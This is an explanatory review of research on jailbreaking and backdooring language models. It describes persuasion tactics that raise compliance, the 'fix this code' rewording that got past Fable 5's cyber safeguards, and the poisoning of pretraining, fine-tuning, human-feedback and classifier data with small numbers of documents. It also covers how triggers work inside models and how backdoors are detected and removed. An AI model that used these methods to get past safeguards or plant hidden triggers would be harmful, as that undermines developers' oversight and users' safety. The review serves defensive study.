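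Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The effect was positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19. Psychology therefore predicted the direction of the effect very well, but was less useful for predicting its size, which depended heavily on how the researchers worded each principle.

The average effect applies to borderline requests. Meincke and colleagues chose drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which left plenty of room for persuasion to work. The same tactics may have little effect on a request that a model always refuses.

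Persuasion may also work on models for a different reason than it works on people. The largest rise, from 47 to 83 per cent, came from getting the model to answer a milder request first. Psychologists attribute this effect in people to a desire for consistency. A model's earlier answer is also an example of compliance in its context, so the model may be continuing a pattern, as in many-shot jailbreaking. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but suggest that models learn human social habits from their training text and that training on human preferences then strengthens them.

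Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* concludes from the much larger effect found in an earlier study that newer models are harder to persuade. But the earlier study also used an easier request, to insult the user, so the difference between the models may be smaller than the two results suggest.

### Theories of why jailbreaks exist

More general theories try to explain why safety-trained models can still be jailbroken at all. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept, such as instructions for baking a cake, and a query, which is the wording that asks for it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that the query changes only their probabilities, and that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible.

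The model's output is then a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Su and colleagues count the output as harmful if the total probability of the harmful answers reaches a set threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 20 per cent, a direct request gives harmful answers a total probability of 1 per cent, and a role-play version of the same request gives them 30 per cent. The attacker has moved the output across the threshold without changing the concept. Su and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of jailbreaking and conclude that, under their assumptions, nobody can prevent jailbreaking.

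Much of this conclusion depends on the assumption that a model can still produce harmful answers after safety training, which is reasonable because researchers have extracted such answers from safety-trained models just by changing how the software picks tokens. But the theory doesn't predict which query will work or how many tries an attacker will need. It also fits personas better than attacks that split a request into harmless parts, because splitting changes the concept too. And it describes only the model, while a provider can add a separate filter that blocks harmful answers after the model produces them.

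Raphaël Millière's *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) traces the weakness to in-context learning. Models are useful because they can learn a new task from the instructions in a prompt, and attackers use the same ability to change how a model behaves. If Millière is right, defending against jailbreaks in general involves the same trade-off with usefulness as defending against many-shot jailbreaking. Better in-context learners should also be more vulnerable, other things being equal. The many-shot results fit this, since larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples. Models from different companies usually differ in other ways too, which may be why capability predicted so little in Davies's comparison.

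Beetham and colleagues offer a more quantitative theory, which treats a jailbreak as alignment in reverse. Safety training adjusts a model to earn a high reward for safe answers, while an attacker looks for prompts that earn a high reward for unsafe ones. In their attack, a language model writes *N* suffixes and the attacker keeps the one with the highest unsafe reward. They compare this with an ideal attacker and prove that a version of the gap in expected reward satisfies

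gap ≤ KL(*ρ*\*, *ρ*₀) / (*N* − 1),

where *ρ*\* is the ideal attacker's distribution of suffixes, *ρ*₀ is the attacking model's distribution, and KL measures how far apart they are. If KL is 10, the gap is at most about 1.1 with 10 suffixes and 0.1 with 100.

The bound predicts that more samples will bring the attacker closer to the ideal, with diminishing returns. Even the ideal attacker might fail, though, because the best suffix might not work against a well-defended model, and the bound doesn't cover this. The bound is also hard to use in advance, because calculating the KL divergence requires knowing which suffixes the ideal attacker would write.

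Beetham and colleagues also propose a measure of vulnerability called Safety-Net, which a developer might estimate before anyone attacks the model. Imagine retraining a safety-trained model to give unsafe answers while keeping it close to its original behaviour. Safety-Net is the amount by which its unsafe reward would still fall short of a fully unsafe model's. A large value would mean that the model's safety is hard to undo. If *d* is the unsafe reward minus the safe reward for a given answer, they prove that

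Safety-Net ≤ (largest *d*) − (smallest *d*).

If *d* ranges from −2 to 3, for example, Safety-Net is at most 5. Beetham and colleagues treat a higher limit as a sign of greater safety, but the true value could still be close to zero even when the limit is high. The measure did correlate with attack success in their early experiments. However, their main targets were older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the measure would help with a current one.

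For now, the most useful predictions come from measurements on the target model. Role probes partly predicted which injections would succeed on gpt-oss-20b, and FAR.AI's random trials showed where expert attacks would do best. These findings are about particular models, and both methods require at least some testing first.

### The dispute over "fix this code"

Predicting success also requires agreement on what counts as a jailbreak, and a dispute in June 2026 showed how widely people can disagree. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against cyberattacks. It gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from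 using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the Amazon report, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps. Anthropic adds that, in one case, the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

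US officials treated the jailbreak as a serious failure. According to David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, the government warned Anthropic about it, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach people who should not have them.

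In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic described a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" but disputed its importance, saying that other models had the same level of ability. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Moussouris went further and denied that the request had bypassed any safeguard. She argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the repair is everyday defensive work, and that a model that couldn't do it would be worse at protecting software. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter against the controls, and that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive.

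The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris argued in July that overly sensitive safeguards keep useful tools from defenders.

The request was probably a jailbreak by Wei and colleagues' definition, because Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws but revealed some when the request was reworded. But that definition depends on what the model refuses, and Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5 to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak could therefore get past the safeguards without giving the user anything dangerous.

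Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The rating would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the request to fix code would score low on added ability, though its simple wording might make it easy to find.

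## How backdoors are planted and what they do inside a model

A backdoor attacker chooses a trigger and relies on training to make it work. Whether the trigger works depends on the poisoned data, the clean data, and any further training by the developer.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

If a few training examples contain a rare phrase followed by odd behaviour, and the rest contain neither, the model can fit both kinds by making the behaviour depend on the phrase. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's goal as minimising

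error on ordinary examples + *λ* × error on examples with the trigger,

where *λ* sets how much the triggered examples count. The first term keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. An attacker who slips examples into someone else's data can't set *λ*, but adding more examples gives the second term more weight.

The attacker's control depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the attacker can write whole documents and publish them where a developer is likely to collect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of a widely used pretraining dataset. But the attacker has no control over the later stages of training, which may weaken the backdoor.

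In supervised fine-tuning, a dishonest contractor could write both the request and the answer, so each example shows the model what to do. An attacker who gives human feedback has less control, because the model writes the answers and the attacker only ranks them. The attack works only if the reward model learns the attacker's preference and reinforcement learning then passes it on to the chat model.

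### A backdoor planted through human feedback

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* found in 2023 that corrupting the reward model was much easier than corrupting the chat model. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and ranks the more harmful answer higher. Before poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer of two answers higher about 73 per cent of the time, with or without the trigger. After they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the preference data, this fell to 42.5 per cent when the trigger was present, but the model's accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

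The chat model began giving harmful answers to triggered prompts only when about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr consider this share probably too large for a real attack, even though their set-up favoured the attacker by leaving the annotators' labels unchecked and using the same prompts in both stages of training. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed only 3 per cent, but it generalised poorly to other topics.

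In the 2023 experiment, the backdoor did not extend to new requests when the researchers used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning alone. They concluded that reinforcement learning made it universal. Souly and colleagues later showed that supervised fine-tuning can also do this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples, and it answered harmful test questions that contained the trigger. Unlike the models in the 2023 experiment, this one had already had full safety training.

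### 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers usually described the attacker's task as poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1 per cent would be a very large amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

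The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

Larger models may make up for the extra clean text by learning more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, 2024) found evidence of this when they fine-tuned 23 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data in which up to 2 per cent of examples were harmful. One set of examples taught the model to write safe code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though in the Gemma 2 family the smaller models were more vulnerable.

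Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and an attacker may need more examples to plant a subtler one. Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In the Llama experiment, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

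However, that experiment varied only the amount of ordinary instruction data. The fine-tuning data also contained refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, always one for each poisoned example. The result therefore shows that adding unrelated data does little to weaken a backdoor, but the experiment did not test the effect of changing the amount of closely related clean data.

Rando and Tramèr had suggested the opposite, that the percentage of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. They found that two rounds of reinforcement learning with 3 per cent poisoned data produced a weaker backdoor than one round with 5 per cent, although the two rounds used more poisoned prompts in total. This is weak evidence, because the second round repeated the same prompts, and a model may learn less from a repeated prompt than from a new one. They also did not vary the amount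 of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

A backdoor may even need clean data to work. Some poisoned examples had little or no effect until Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues added clean examples of the same kind (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026).

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers, containing no German, for users with one particular first name. An earlier study had found that such data can pass on a model's habits to another copy of the same model, an effect called subliminal learning. Fine-tuning a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists did not make it answer in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written normally for other users, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never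 otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the additional steps were not the cause.

They found the same pattern in three experiments that did not rely on subliminal learning. The table shows how often the planted behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Planted behaviour | Poisoned data only | With clean data of the same kind |
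|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names of birds | Writing as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a test | Broadly harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Labelling other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the trigger was a system prompt that asked the model to cheat. Developers sometimes add such a prompt during training so that the model links cheating to the request and behaves well without it. Under an ordinary prompt, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers 4.5 per cent of the time, about as often as before training.

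Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model could attribute the behaviour to either. Attributing it to the task requires a smaller change to the model, because the task makes up most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name. The model then doesn't show the behaviour in a chat, where the task is absent. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves only the trigger to explain it. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

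*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*nₚ* + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*𝒸)],

where *nₚ* and *n*𝒸 are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent resistance to changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 76 per cent if the tasks are identical, and has no effect if they are unrelated.

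The experiments mostly fit this account. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data brought the rate of German answers back to zero. The backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists, however much clean data there was. But the regression can't explain why Gemma-3-4B learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language experiments were limited to fine-tuning two small models, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

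These results may explain why earlier studies disagreed about clean data. Unrelated examples can leave a backdoor almost unchanged, as in the fine-tuning of Llama, while closely matched examples can help the model isolate the trigger. This difference doesn't explain why attacks through human feedback required such a high percentage of poisoned examples, since the clean examples there were also harmful prompts without the trigger. A reward model trained on preferences may be a less reliable way to teach a behaviour.

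### Does later training remove a backdoor?

A backdoor planted early has to survive the rest of training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into language models and found that standard safety training failed to remove them. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues did not plant them during pretraining, so the experiment is better evidence of what a saboteur with access to a nearly finished model could do than of what poisoned web pages could do.

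Souly and colleagues describe the evidence on whether pretraining backdoors survive later training as inconclusive. An earlier study found that gibberish backdoors survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but it used models of at most 7 billion parameters and more poisoned data. In their own language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, though every version had worked almost perfectly at first. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

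A backdoor meant for Apertus, a family of open models, may have failed. The models' pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make them reply in German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report that the trigger did not work reliably in preliminary tests of the released models. They suspect that there were too few examples, which would fit the pretraining experiments in which 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor. Later training could also have erased the backdoor.

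Planting a backdoor during pretraining is probably harder when the goal is to disable refusal than when it is to produce gibberish. The model sees the trigger before it has learned to refuse, so the trigger's effect has to persist through the later safety training that teaches refusal. None of these experiments tested that sequence.

### Poisoned jailbreak detectors

An attacker can also poison the separate classifiers that screen prompts for jailbreaks. Some developers retrain these classifiers whenever someone finds a new attack, using many automatically generated variations of it. This lets them respond quickly, but it also lets text written by attackers influence the training data.

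*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on an open classifier, Llama Guard 4. The attacker could alter only the jailbreak examples, not the harmless ones or any labels. Poisoning 1 per cent of the training set was enough to cause two kinds of failure. In one, the classifier blocked harmless prompts about a chosen subject or in a chosen format, in some cases all of them. In attacks on five academic subjects, it blocked an average of 78 per cent of harmless questions on the target subject and about 5 per cent of those on other subjects.

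In the other attack, the attacker planted a trigger that made the classifier pass harmful prompts as safe up to 96 per cent of the time. The trigger also worked with kinds of jailbreak that the classifier had just learned to detect. This backdoor doesn't change the chat model, which may still refuse a harmful prompt that gets past the classifier. Huang and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of the retraining process, and a company's additional checks might catch some of the poisoned examples.

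### Triggers that use ordinary language heads

To study how a trigger works inside a model, researchers need one that is harmless and whose effect is easy to measure. The developers of Gaperon, a family of mostly English and French models, planted two such triggers during pretraining. Each is a three-word Latin sequence that makes the model continue an English text in French or German. A team at Inria, the French computer science institute, published three studies of these triggers in 2026.

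Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether a trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French or German. They ran Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters on English text followed by a fake trigger, and replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. The effect of the head is

log P(first word in the target language | head replaced) − log P(the same word | nothing replaced).

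A positive number means the head carries information that helps the model switch language. The test was repeated without triggers to find the heads that matter for ordinary language choice. In this version, each head's output on English text was replaced with its average output on French or German text.

They then compared the ten strongest heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number of different heads in the two sets together. If two sets of ten share *m* heads, the index is

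*m* / (20 − *m*).

The values ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads, 3/17) to 0.43 (six shared heads, 6/14). Choosing heads at random would give an average below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components rather than building separate ones.

The overlap is clearly more than chance, but at least four of the ten trigger heads were not among the top ten for language. Some overlap is expected because both tests measure what makes a French or German word more likely, so any head that helps produce French words will tend to rank high in both.

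Removing the shared heads made German text much less predictable for the models, both after the trigger and in ordinary German, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it, so they can produce it without these heads.

### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored one part of the original activations at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for French over English came back:

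recovery = (restored − noise) / (original − noise).

The preference for French is the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. It was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If restoring one component raised it to 3.1, that would recover 4.0 of the 6.4-point difference, or about 62 per cent.

The signal passes through three stages. In roughly layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The heads seem to combine the tokens of each word before combining the three words. When the words were reordered, the trigger still worked at least 96 per cent of the time in most orders, but shuffling the tokens within and between words mostly eliminated its effect.

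The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that language probes don't detect. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English text. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the probes classified the triggered text as English. But the signal was still present, because replacing the activation of the last trigger token at any layer almost completely stopped the switch to French. In the last layer, the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect.

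Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as lying in a subspace perpendicular to the model's French direction. The evidence for this geometry is weak because the French direction, as they acknowledge, is poorly defined in those layers. They have stronger evidence that probes trained on ordinary French miss the hidden signal, which later produces French.

The replacement test is also weaker evidence about the late layers than it seems. A language model predicts the next token from the activation at the last position, so damaging that activation just before the output will disrupt almost any behaviour. The researchers found that this could make the model produce nonsense.

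### Do the two findings conflict?

One study reports that the trigger uses the model's language components, and the other reports that language probes don't detect its signal. Both can be true because they mostly concern different layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the most prominent shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes' output was "English". The signal could keep a separate form until it joins the model's usual pathway for producing French near the end. Kulumba and colleagues interpret their last stage this way and say it confirms the earlier study.

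The two studies agree less on the details. The earlier one identified attention heads, while the later one attributes most of the final step to a feed-forward network. The later study also reports that no individual component in layers 8 to 30, where the shared heads are, adds to the signal, except for an unstable contribution from attention in layer 17. The studies replaced the trigger with different things and measured different outputs, which may explain the discrepancy. Running both tests on the same prompts could settle it.

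### Detecting a trigger is different from controlling it

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, trained on the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, to look for smaller features within these signals. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with plain requests for a translation, so that they would not mistake a general feature for French for a trigger detector. They scored each feature by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how many triggered prompts the feature detects with how rarely it responds to anything else.

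Many features in layer 15 of the larger model scored at or near a perfect 1, but most of them did not control the model's behaviour. In one set of features taken from attention outputs, the best detector scored 1. Removing that set's candidate features did not reduce the switch to French, and adding them to ordinary prompts produced French at most 1 per cent of the time.

The features that did control the behaviour came from the full activation, which accumulates the outputs of all the layers so far. Removing a selected group of these features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent. Adding a single feature when the trigger was absent produced French 89 per cent of the time. These are the best results from many training runs, so they show that such features exist, but not that an auditor would find them easily.

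German was easier to suppress than to produce. Removing features cut German continuations from 92 per cent to zero, but adding them in the same layer produced no German. German made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, so one feature may not be enough to make the model write in it.

A third kind of feature reflected the outcome without causing it. Antoun and colleagues found features in the last layer that promoted common French words, but removing them did not stop the trigger from working, because earlier layers had already determined that the output would be in French.

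### From language switching to refusal

A trigger that makes the model switch to French uses an ability that the model exercises freely. A trigger that disables refusal has to overcome something the model learned in safety training, and may need different mechanisms. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also take over existing components, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that other triggers follow the same route. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to show the same division of roles, with some features recognising a trigger and others passing on its effect, but they do not expect the same layers or features to fill those roles.

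Some evidence suggests that a harmful trigger also acts on mechanisms the model already has. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that a planted trigger that disables refusal in Llama-2-7B weakens the signal along the refusal direction.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best causal evidence. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3-8B, including one that disabled refusal, one that locked the model behind a password and one that inserted a fixed message. For each, they gave the clean and backdoored models the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that differed most between the two models. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of these three backdoors.

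Suppressing either of two of these features reduced the success of the refusal-disabling backdoor by 98 per cent. Amplifying a different feature made the model give harmful answers to 72 per cent of prompts that did not contain the trigger. These results are not an independent test, because the researchers had used this backdoor to choose the features. But the features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to choose them. For example, suppressing one feature reduced unsafe advice tied to a particular country by 81 per cent. The effect was weaker on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing the best feature reduced its success by 42 per cent.

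This shows that a refusal-disabling backdoor can share features with other backdoors, but not that it uses the components behind the model's ordinary refusals, which would be the equivalent of the Gaperon result. The shared features might even reflect fine-tuning in general, since the method compares a model before and after fine-tuning. A closer parallel would be to find the heads that control ordinary refusal and the heads that carry the trigger, and count how many are the same. For now, there is some evidence from harmful backdoors that triggers act through components also used for other purposes, but the three-stage route has been shown only for one French trigger.

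### Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary tests miss a successful backdoor, and inspecting the training data is also unreliable. Clarke and colleagues produced a backdoor from number lists that contained no trace of the planted behaviour, and training a model on the suspicious part of the data alone would have made that part look harmless. A better test would be to train a small model on the full mixture. They also suggest removing templates or tags that identify each source before combining the data, since any such mark could become a trigger.

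If a trigger works through ordinary components, as Lasnier and colleagues argue, detectors that look for unusual activity may find little. Looking for signs of the planted behaviour can also fail, as the language probes did in Gaperon's middle layers. The sparse autoencoders detected the trigger almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and used it to choose the features.

To partly simulate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some of the resulting features could still turn English text into French or German more than 90 per cent of the time. In a later layer, removing features reduced the rate of triggered French from 75 to 39 per cent. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to tell which features mattered, and a real auditor would have none.

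An auditor could instead train a detector on known backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the refusal-disabling backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, where guessing gives 0.5. That may be enough to choose prompts for closer inspection, but not to monitor a busy service, where triggered prompts would be so rare that nearly all alarms would be false.

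Removing a backdoor means stopping the planted behaviour while leaving the rest of the model intact. Disrupting the whole activation at the end of Gaperon's trigger stops the switch to French but can also ruin the output. Removing selected features is more precise, but an auditor has to find features that control the behaviour, not just ones that detect the trigger. Further training on clean data is simpler and doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it worked slowly and unevenly in the pretraining experiments.

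Developers can also try to stop a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the shared features from the model's activations during training on poisoned data, which made the model less likely to use them. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the refusal-disabling backdoor from 95 to 3 per cent. It worked less well against backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests, probably because these overlap with normal safety behaviour, and it reduced the success rate of the country-based backdoor in Gemma-3-4B only from 32 to 29 per cent. Developers don't need to know the new trigger to use this method, but they must assume that the new backdoor will use the same features as the known ones. An attacker who knew which features the developer was removing could try to plant a backdoor that avoids them.

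## Where the comparison with backdoors holds and where it fails

A universal jailbreak string and a trigger that disables refusal can have exactly the same effect, and one notation covers both. Let *F*(*x*; *θ*) be the answer that a model with weights *θ* gives to a harmful request *x*. A poisoner picks a trigger *t* and changes the weights to *θ*′ so that

*F*(*x* + *t*; *θ*′) complies, while *F*(*x*; *θ*′) refuses.

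A jailbreaker leaves the weights alone and searches for a change *T* to the request such that

*F*(*T*(*x*); *θ*) complies.

If *T* adds the same string *s* to every request, the two attacks have the same form. Someone who received the finished model without its training history could not tell from its answers whether *s* was planted or discovered. Such a backdoor therefore gives the poisoned model a universal jailbreak that the attacker knows in advance.

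However, a string that works on a model is no evidence that anyone tampered with its training. The notation also does not describe what happens between the input and the answer, so two strings with the same effect may act through different parts of the model. Instead of adding a string, *T* can translate the request or build a long conversation around it, differently for each *x*.

The poisoner also has to keep the model's behaviour normal without the trigger, which is difficult. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, tried five existing ways of poisoning fine-tuning data on Llama-3-8B. The model answered 64 to 75 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 66 to 73 per cent without it. The trigger made no difference because training had removed the model's safety in general. When the researchers added examples of refusal to the data, the rate without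 the trigger fell to between 0 and 5 per cent, while the rate with it stayed above 50 per cent. This fits the finding by Clarke and colleagues that clean data can help a model isolate a trigger.

### Universal perturbations and natural backdoors

Researchers first noticed the resemblance in image classifiers. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a trained classifier mislabel most of the images it appears on. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) called it a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect as a trigger but exists in models that nobody has poisoned.

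They named two differences. A poisoner can choose any trigger, while the model's weights determine which perturbations work. Planted triggers also usually succeed much more often than perturbations, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. They offered the second difference as a general observation, not the result of a matched test.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) called existing backdoors "weaker versions of UAPs" (universal adversarial perturbations), because a poisoner has to change both the model and the input, while a perturbation changes only the input. But access to the model also let them plant a backdoor with a one-pixel trigger, and another that made a model for counting faces identify particular people. The attacker doesn't even have to change the input if the trigger occurs naturally, as when a poisoned classifier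 rates every film review containing a certain name as positive.

On one view, perturbations and triggers both add to the input a feature that the model treats as evidence for a certain output. An attacker who uses a perturbation finds such a feature already in the model, while an attacker who uses a trigger puts it there.

Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations are similar enough that one well-known backdoor detector, Neural Cleanse, works by searching for perturbations. It looks for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give any image a chosen label. Since a large enough patch exists for any classifier, it treats only an unusually small one as a sign of poisoning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaded the detector by training a backdoored model to resist such patches. The smallest patch the detector could find was larger than the one for a clean model, yet the planted trigger still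 worked 99.9 per cent of the time and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for the same kind of weakness in 56 downloaded models that had been trained normally. They found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture produced the chosen label on 93.8 per cent of 50,000 test images. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the model's classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data.

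These results weaken the second difference that Gao and colleagues named, since a natural trigger can be both small and reliable. They don't overturn it, because Tao and colleagues reported the best patterns from a deliberate search and did not plant a trigger in the same models for comparison.

Tao and colleagues also proposed a definition that covers both cases. Under it, a model has a backdoor vulnerability, however it arose, if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs and one fixed transformation sends most inputs to the attacker's chosen class without changing what a person would see in them. If we extend this definition to chat models, a universal jailbreak suffix is a natural backdoor. This definition is useful to a defender who wants to know what an attacker could do, but not to an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged the model.

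The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran into the same difficulty in TrojAI, its programme on detecting backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that models learn faulty shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much as they exploit planted triggers. This makes the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear.

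The analogy with classifiers is limited because, as *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out, attacks on classifiers cause errors, while jailbreaks release unsafe outputs. An attacker who fools a classifier may need only the same wrong label for every image. A jailbroken model has to give a different, relevant answer to each request, but it draws those answers from its own knowledge, so the attack only has to prevent the refusal. The same is true of a backdoor that disables refusal, so in this respect it is more like a jailbreak than like a backdoor in a classifier.

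### Searching poisoned chat models

A 2024 competition was the closest thing to a direct contest between planted triggers and discovered strings. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, poisoned five copies of Llama-2 7B, each with its own trigger, and invited teams to find the suffix that produced the most harmful answers from each. A reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

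The planted trigger beat every submission on four of the five models. On three of those the margin was less than 0.3 points, but one of the three closest submissions was the planted trigger without its last character. On the fifth model, a submitted suffix that shared no tokens with the planted trigger beat it, lowering the average score from 3.2 to −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the trigger. The winning team found this suffix by making the model's usual refusal less probable, which is how one would search for a jailbreak.

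A planted trigger is therefore not always the most effective string, even in a model trained to respond to it. The competition used only poisoned models, so we can't tell whether the winning suffix exploited an ordinary weakness in safety training or one that the poisoning created. The poisoning was also unusually heavy, affecting 25 per cent of the training data. The two best teams found likely trigger tokens by comparing the five models, which a real auditor could rarely do.

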